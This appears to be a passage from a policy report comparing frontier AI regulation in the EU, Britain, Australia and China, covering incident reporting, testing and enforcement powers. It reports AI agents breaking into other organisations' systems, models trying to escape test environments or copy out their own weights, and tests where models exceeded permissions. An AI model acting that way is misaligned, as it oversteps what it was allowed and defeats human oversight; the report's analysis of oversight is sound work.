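The other issue is timing. The ban would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the government would have 180 days to set up the system for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the ban does cover existing laws, companies could go up to six months without a working duty to report incidents to either the state or federal government. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

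## What does the European Union require, and can it enforce it?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating, the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A company has to tell the Commission that a very large model is coming, look for serious risks, reduce them and report what goes wrong, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

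### The duties in the Act

The strictest rules for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The annotated text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is covered unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise.

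Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk.

The Commission can designate other models on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel is a group of 60 outside experts, whose appointment the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority of the panel can send an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A company that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

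Once the rules cover a model, *Article 55* gives its developer four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, from attack.

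These duties also apply to models whose weights anyone can download, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. The American review framework exempts those models.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how soon a company has to report. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice provides most of these details. It covers four risks, which Kodama and Chen list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's law has no equivalent category for harmful manipulation.

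A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a safety framework. As in California, the framework describes how the company assesses and limits risk, but under the Code it should also state in advance how much risk the company will accept. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

The company then writes a model report for each new model. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should receive it by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore not see the full report until three weeks after the model's release.

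Under the Code, the company should also bring in independent evaluators. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release and, where security allows, a version with few safeguards and access to the model's written reasoning. The company can skip independent evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Its security plans must at least cover non-state hackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy out its own weights. They must cover foreign intelligence services only if the company expects those services to attack.

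For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

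The deadline for the first report depends on urgency as well as severity, which is presumably why a report on a failing power grid is due sooner than one on a death. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of the resolution, it sends a final report, which has to explain the root cause.

Under the second row, a theft of weights must be reported even if nobody is hurt, which California's law does not require. But the table lists only things that have happened, so none of the four deadlines applies if a model tries to break out of its test environment and fails.

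The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That statement gives companies more reassurance than the White House did in October, though it does not give them immunity.

### Who signed, and what it changes

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

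Meta refused to sign the Code. It has the same legal duties as signatories but has to justify its own measures, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. Signatories can point to the Code instead, and the Commission considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

A company that signs the Code can still face enforcement. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission could decide that a company that followed the Code had broken the law, though this would be awkward because the Commission itself assessed the Code as adequate.

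### One model from training to release

The model from the first section needs 9 × 10^25 operations, or about 105 days of training. Suppose its developer has signed the Code and wants to sell it in Europe.

1. Planning. The developer can calculate the total before training starts, so its two weeks arguably begin when it settles on the plan. Even if it waited for the model to cross the threshold, that would happen after about 12 days of training (105 ÷ 9), and the notification would be due by day 26.
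2. Training. The developer completes its safety framework within four weeks of the notification. It protects the weights and runs quick tests as the model improves.
3. Testing. Training ends on day 105. The developer tests the finished model in full, adds safeguards and gives outside evaluators their 20 business days, which takes it to about day 133.
4. Release. The developer decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, sends in the model report and puts the model on the market. It doesn't have to wait for an answer.
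5. Use. The developer monitors the model, reports serious incidents and updates the model report as things change.

By day 133 the Commission has known about the model for at least 15 weeks, but it may not have seen any test results. The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials who want more information before release have to ask for it.

### What the AI Office can do

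The AI Office says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If these don't settle its concerns, it turns to its formal powers, which let it demand documents, information and access to the model for testing. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August governs how companies provide that access and how the Commission appoints outside experts to help, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

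The Commission's strongest power is in *Article 93*, which lets it ask a company to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall doesn't require such a concern and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The article also sets no limit on how long a restriction lasts, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make the US government renew its orders every 90 days. A court would probably expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall, but a company can't tell from *Article 93* how strong that evidence must be.

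The Commission can enforce its requests with fines. Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, withholding access, giving misleading answers or ignoring a request to withdraw a model. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it gets a hearing first. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

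For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €300 million. With the one-in-ten chance of discovery used earlier, hiding an incident would carry an expected fine of up to €30 million, compared with at most $100,000 in California. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first offence, but even a tenth of it would far exceed California's maximum for one violation.

A recall works only for a model that runs on the company's own servers, not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

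### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until August, but wrote the requests on the assumption that companies had used the time to prepare. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

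The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but it makes the requests hard for outsiders to interpret, since a company that has not received one may be cooperating well or may still receive one later.

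The Commission's tone hardened after agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

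Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over its breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked about external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall.

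So the office has used the mildest of its formal powers, within weeks of getting them. Whether it can go much further depends partly on its staff. Before August it had more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. These figures, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Britain's AISI, which has no law to enforce, has over 100 technical staff. Forty people can read model reports from a handful of developers and question them about weak points, but they would struggle to test every new frontier model themselves. For most models, the office will have to rely on what the companies and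 their evaluators send.

Whistleblowers could make up for some of this. Since August, EU law has barred retaliation against employees who report breaches of the Act, but only if EU law governs their contracts. An engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco would normally have to rely on California law, or on the company's promise under the Code not to retaliate.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

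The OpenAI and Anthropic cases raise a legal problem that more staff wouldn't solve. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. If they are right, the AI Office can't penalise a company for letting an unreleased model escape, however much damage the model does.

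The Commission has a decent answer in *Article 55*, which requires developers to address risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. Those words would have very little effect if the Act did not cover anything before release. The deadline for notification can also pass while a model is still in training. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two provisions is to hold a company responsible for how it developed any model it puts on the European market, while leaving models it never offers there outside the Act.

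Even under that reading, a developer could keep its most capable model for its own research, or sell it only outside the EU, and have no obligations to the Commission for that model. California at least asks developers for summaries of the risks from internal use.

The timing also complicates enforcement. OpenAI's duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Hugging Face breach happened in July, shortly before the Commission could enforce them. A fine for the breach itself would probably lead to a long dispute over whether the new powers apply retroactively. The Commission would have a simpler case if a company now gave it a false or incomplete answer, or still had the same weakness in its test environments.

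### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026, a few weeks before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment delayed some of the Act's rules, but not those for frontier models.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
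| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The Omnibus also kept an older concession that gives models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. It moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into separate machinery law. But it added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

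The Omnibus made only one change to the rules for general-purpose models. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. Meta can therefore be more confident that the Code will stay voluntary.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. The EU's legislators concluded that the benefits of keeping the old date wouldn't justify the added costs. Virkkunen at first opposed any delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, but stressed that the standards had to be ready.

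European Digital Rights and other civil-society groups said the wider package of proposals, which included the Omnibus, would roll back people's rights. They have a point about high-risk systems, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the new requirements. For such products the 16-month delay may become a permanent exemption, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

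The legislators' reason for the delay is still fair, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But the delay also takes pressure off the people who are late. The earlier proposal to tie the start of the rules to the arrival of the standards would have taken off even more. With the fixed dates in the final text, everyone at least knows when the extra time runs out.

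More important for frontier developers, the Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these products, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Act's articles on models contain no such right of inspection. The office may use what it finds for any purpose under the Act, so inspecting a chatbot could produce evidence about the model behind it, but only if the records are in Europe.

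The same office now has far more to supervise. The Omnibus promises it "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, so the money still depends on annual negotiations between governments and the European Parliament.

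## Why has Britain not legislated, and what does Australia plan?

The British government employs over a hundred specialists to study frontier models, but no law obliges developers to give them access. Labour promised binding rules in 2024, but on 6 December 2026 its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against them on the BBC. Australia, by contrast, announced in November that it would impose mandatory duties on frontier developers and create a regulator to enforce them. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so both governments have to work out what they can require of foreign companies.

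### Testing by agreement

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in 2023. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, explains that AISI tests new models before and after release. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily. AISI can't order a company to hand over a model, disclose its own test results or fix a weakness, and a company that ignores AISI's advice breaks no law.

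At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let AISI test models before deployment, but they may not always have done so. Politico later reported that AISI could not get access to some models, and a committee of MPs raised concerns about this in 2024, according to Computer Weekly.

The British government's general policy is to regulate AI "at the point of use", so the medicines regulator, for example, oversees an AI tool for diagnosis. This works less well for a frontier model, which belongs to no single sector and can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

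### A bill promised since 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, made a similar commitment. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and the government later promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to a brief by the campaign group ControlAI.

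In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Parliament has since begun a new session, and by October 2026, as Rough notes, the government had introduced no such legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

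By mid-2026 some Labour peers were impatient for legislation. Baroness Alexander told the House of Lords in June, "The question is simply: when?" (Hansard, 2026). She attributed the delay to a fear of impeding growth. She also thought that President Trump's order of that week compelled companies to submit their models for review, although submission is voluntary.

Pressure to legislate grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers went further and backed a ban on superintelligence, which the government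 called the wrong approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

Ministers kept their options open through the autumn. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to MPs on 23 September that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour achieved little until 1833, when the state created factory inspectors to enforce them. The history supports his view that expertise matters, but it also supports his critics, because the 1833 Act gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills and AISI's testers have no comparable right of access.

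On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham made public a letter in which AISI warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces the exchange with MPs. Burnham proposed four international guardrails:

- people keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
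- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), also promised a cabinet committee on AI and a cyber security law, but not a frontier AI bill.

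Six days later Reynolds ruled out a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law, and that no country could pass one alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The government has had a different reason for waiting at almost every stage. Aligning with Washington, writing a broader bill and protecting growth were all reasons to legislate later, but Reynolds's objection is likely to last because British dependence on foreign models is unlikely to end soon.

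### The ten gaps

The most detailed official case for a law came from a cross-party committee of MPs on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definitions of acceptable harm and risk;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
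4. too little control over internal deployment, training and containment;
5. no duty to produce evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models with downloadable weights;
9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

AISI can access a model only with the developer's consent, so the developer can decide which version it sees, how early and for how long. A statutory power to require access would matter most if a company stopped cooperating or a new developer never started. The European Commission has had such a power since August, although its AI safety unit is much smaller than AISI.

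**Evidence before release.** Access lets officials look for dangers themselves, whereas a duty to produce evidence makes the company explain why it thinks the model is safe enough. That suits a small public body, which can question a company's reasoning faster than it can repeat all the tests. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies provide something similar in their model reports, but only by the day of release. The committee calls the missing evidence "safety-proof evidence", a high standard because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm. A law would have to state how much risk is acceptable and what evidence is enough, so Parliament could not close this gap without also closing the first.

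**Incident reporting.** The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres, managed IT providers and essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would have no duty to do so merely because it built the model. The developer might be the only one to know that an AI agent was responsible, or that the same agent had broken into other systems. After the summer's incidents, the government also announced a team to respond when AI agents go wrong, but the team can only respond to incidents that someone tells it about.

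The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when officials and a company disagree about safety. A company could release a model on the same day that AISI concluded it was too dangerous to release. The committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. The American order against Anthropic's models in June shows why a law giving the government power to stop a model should also limit that power.

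The committee doesn't think one law would be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also argues that regulation would help the economy, because people will not adopt AI they distrust, and cites estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But those estimates don't show that a safety law would lead more people to use AI.

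A British government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. Burnham already accepts part of the argument, since his guardrails include incident reporting and independent checks, but only as aims for an international agreement. None of the guardrails would give a government the power to stop a model. Reynolds has refused pre-release testing, at least for now.

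### The case for staying voluntary

Officials fear that a new regulator could cost AISI its early access to American models, Constantin writes, citing The Guardian. Companies can show AISI unfinished work knowing that it cannot fine them or block a launch, but they would be more likely to send their lawyers first if they were dealing with a regulator. In March 2026 Narayan defended AISI's collaboration with companies as a way for both sides to share information, and said that AISI had found many weaknesses in companies' models, according to Parallel Parliament.

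AISI also competes with the companies for staff, and early access to unreleased models is probably part of what attracts them. The committee itself wants to protect both the companies' cooperation and AISI's ability to keep skilled staff. Britain could do this by leaving AISI as a tester and giving the legal powers to another body. It already separates the two roles in aviation, where accident investigators don't work for the regulator. ControlAI would instead make AISI the regulator, which would avoid building a second expert body but put more strain on AISI's relations with developers.

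Another obstacle, which the committee concedes, is that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction. Reynolds said that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He overstated the problem, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the other large American developers sell their models in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

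It is unclear whether developers would withdraw from Britain if it legislated. They have kept selling in the EU, which has much stricter rules, but the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so Britain has less bargaining power. But having no law did not protect Britain's access in June, when Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable worldwide because of an American order. Nor would it stop the American government from restricting a model to the United States.

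Reynolds's argument, like the objection about competition with China, is much stronger against compulsory testing than against compulsory reporting. A company might avoid a testing rule by launching in Britain last or not at all. But large developers already have to report incidents in California and the EU, and they are very unlikely to leave Britain to avoid sending the same report to one more government. Ministers have not explained why the reporting part of the 2024 promise has to wait for the G20.

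Supporters of the international route include Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, who called on 5 December for independent evaluation before release to become an established part of AI development, as it is for aircraft and medicines. She included models with downloadable weights. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is at least 25,000 times as much. An international agreement would share the work among countries and leave companies fewer places to avoid testing. But G20 agreements depend on consensus and don't bind companies unless each country passes its own rules, so Britain would probably still need a law.

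### Australia's six duties

In July 2026 Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory AI standards that concentrated on data centres and copyright. The consultation on those standards in September added safety rules for frontier models, including a duty to report "rogue AI" incidents. A journalist who covered the consultation was "pleasantly surprised", because experts had been asking for such rules without much response (cmwlsn, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026).

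By then the government had a case of its own to deal with, because an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese announced the new duties. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, lists six. A frontier developer would have to:

- keep security controls in place during development and deployment;
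- identify and manage serious risks;
- submit its models to independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of significant incidents;
- publish its safety and security frameworks;
- update its practices as standards change.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose penalties. Mills expects legislation in early 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing it. The Australian government says the rules will build trust and attract investment. British ministers also want investment but have concluded that such rules would deter it.

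The plan leaves most details of the duties undefined. It covers developers of the most technologically advanced models, but sets no compute threshold or other test for identifying those models. "Rapidly" could mean 24 hours or 15 days. The government has not settled the penalties or said who may carry out an evaluation. It has also suggested a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm, but there is no draft text yet.

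The table compares the plan with the present position in Britain and the EU on the four gaps described above.

| | Britain now | European Union now | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement with the developer | The Commission can demand it | Independent evaluation, by bodies not yet named |
| Evidence before release | No duty | Model report by the day of release, under a voluntary code | Published frameworks; timing of evaluations unclear |
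| Incident reporting | No duty specific to AI developers | Required by law; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Required, with no deadline yet |
| Power to stop a model | None specific to frontier models | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Not among the six duties |

### Rules for companies based abroad

Australia's duties would fall on frontier companies "seeking to operate" in the country, according to EconoTimes. The EU also regulates foreign developers through its market, but its Act applies to models that a company sells, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model still in testing. A law that applied to companies could avoid this dispute. If OpenAI does business in Australia, Parliament could require it to report every serious incident that affects the country, including one caused by a model it has never released. Australia has not published a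 bill, so it is unclear whether its law will do this.

Penalties are easiest to collect from a company with an office, a bank account or customers in the country. American courts generally refuse to enforce another government's fines, so an American developer with none of these in Australia could ignore an Australian fine. Other developers would have to decide whether the Australian market is worth the cost of complying. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year that earns 2% of it in Australia would give up $200 million a year in sales by leaving. It would not do that to avoid a reporting rule like the one Biden proposed, for which the highest cost estimate was $815,500 per company per year, about 0.4% of those sales.

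Compulsory evaluation is a harder case. If it took three months, the developer could launch everywhere else on time and let Australian customers wait. The company would lose some sales, but Australian businesses would spend those months using an older model while foreign competitors used the new one. A small country can avoid much of this delay by accepting evaluations done elsewhere. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other governments, so British testers could in principle evaluate models for the Australian regulator, although Britain has no law requiring such evaluations.

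Large technology companies have resisted Australian regulation before. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for Australian users rather than accept a law on paying publishers. Within a week, it agreed to restore news after the government offered amendments. Reynolds's fear of losing access is therefore reasonable, although that dispute was about large payments and ended quickly. In 2024 X blocked a video of a stabbing, but only for users in Australia. The country's online safety regulator tried to make X remove the video worldwide, but a federal judge refused to extend an order to hide it from all users.

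An order to stop a frontier model would probably have the same limit. It could end sales in Australia, but a criminal abroad could still use the model against an Australian hospital. A national law has even less effect on models with publicly released weights, which Australians could download from a foreign website and run themselves. The British committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way. A regulator could act against local companies that host such a model, but not against every copy.

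A country like Australia or Britain can therefore expect to enforce disclosure duties, at least against companies that want to sell there. It could require developers to send it the reports they already send to California or Brussels, by the same deadlines, and to report incidents that affect its own people. It has much less control over how a company in San Francisco trains and contains its models, because the country's inspectors have no right to enter the company's premises and must rely on what the company or another government chooses to share.

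## How do China, South Korea and other countries do it?

Unlike Britain and Australia, China has leading AI developers inside its borders. It requires them to undergo an official review before they offer a generative AI service to the public. No law in the EU or the United States does this. But the review focuses mainly on the content a model produces, and much less on whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. South Korea has put safety duties for frontier models into law but postponed the fines. Most other governments rely on guidance.

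### China's filing system

In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and several other agencies issued interim measures for generative AI. Anyone who offers the Chinese public a service with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes" must file it with the authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot.

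A company with its own model applies through the CAC's provincial office and completes the filing with the national body. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model only has to register the app locally. Developers must also file their algorithms with the central CAC. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes this as a "dual filing". A live app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

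The company does most of the testing itself or hires someone to do it, and officials then test the model with their own questions. The standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, set out the tests in February 2024. They later became the basis of a national standard. The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

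The pass marks are precise:

- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and in a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer, including some on Chinese politics and history. A model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

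A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it would be useless for biological weapons, where even one useful answer could be too many. The 2024 text told companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help to make malware and weapons, but it set no tests for these behaviours.

In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is twice the maximum length of the American review. The average covers only Beijing, which has the most filings of any city and gives companies one-to-one help.

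The number of filed services grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, plus 955 registered apps (CAC, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services*, 2026). The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, or about three per working day. Britain's AISI had tested only about 30 models in all by April. At about three filings a day, few Chinese services can be getting the kind of examination AISI carries out, even though provincial offices share the work.

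What China calls "filing" amounts to a licence for public services, because a company can't lawfully launch a covered service until the filing is complete. The Ministry of Public Security calls it an entry procedure. A company can still train a model and use it internally without filing, because the interim measures exempt technology not offered to the public in China.

### Political content and severe risks

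The best evidence on what filing achieves comes from police inspections in China. In 2026 the Ministry of Public Security had its local cyber units inspect models and services that had already completed the filing process. When it announced the results on 6 December, the ministry wrote that filing "is not proof of safety" (*National Business Daily*, *Generative AI Security Needs Us All*, 2026, in Chinese). Most operators were still concentrating on reducing wrong outputs and had no verifiable control over how outputs and data were used. Some had bought security equipment and never used it.

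The companies' priorities are hardly surprising, since the tests they have to pass are mostly about content.

Chinese officials have paid more attention to severe risks in 2026, though so far mostly in non-binding documents. In September TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance that includes a section on preventing loss of control and an appendix on AI agents. The preface warns of automated cyberattacks and of models that improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control. American safety researchers have similar concerns, and *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark that is partly about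 more ordinary problems, such as data leaks and false answers.

In Xinhua's *A Warning on AI Overreach* (2026, in Chinese), Hu Naying of CAICT, a state research institute, wrote that China needed to improve how it evaluates models during development, tests for dangerous autonomy and monitors models after release. In CAICT's tests, some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and new tests whenever a model gets a major update, new tools or wider permissions. That an official at a state institute is asking for these tests suggests that the filing process doesn't already provide them.

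A binding law may follow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said the government was speeding up AI legislation, with safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under supervision. Ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026, in Chinese) presents this as one of the most comprehensive safety regimes in the world, but that claim is premature because the law's text has not been published.

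In July the CAC had proposed a narrower change, reported in CCTV News' *New Draft Rules Cover Online AI and Protection of Minors* (2026, in Chinese). It would put the security assessment for services that can sway public opinion into a higher-ranking regulation, and let officials ban serious offenders from the industry.

The courts could also put pressure on developers. Under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault, but according to the official commentary, developers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. Yablonskaya (2026) explains the opinion in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

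### What Chinese companies have to report

The reporting duty in the interim measures covers content. A provider that discovers its model producing illegal material must stop the output, retrain the model and tell the authorities. General cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give network operators four hours to report a serious incident, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure.

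These deadlines are far shorter than California's 15 days or the two days that Europe's Code of Practice allows for its most urgent cases. But they apply to incidents that cause ordinary cyber damage, such as an outage or a large data leak. A model that broke out of its test environment without causing such damage would probably not trigger them. Wang said developers and operators should actively disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which suggests the new law may cover such cases.

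China and the United States also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents after their presidents met in September. The channel is between governments, so they can share only what companies have told them.

### Open weights

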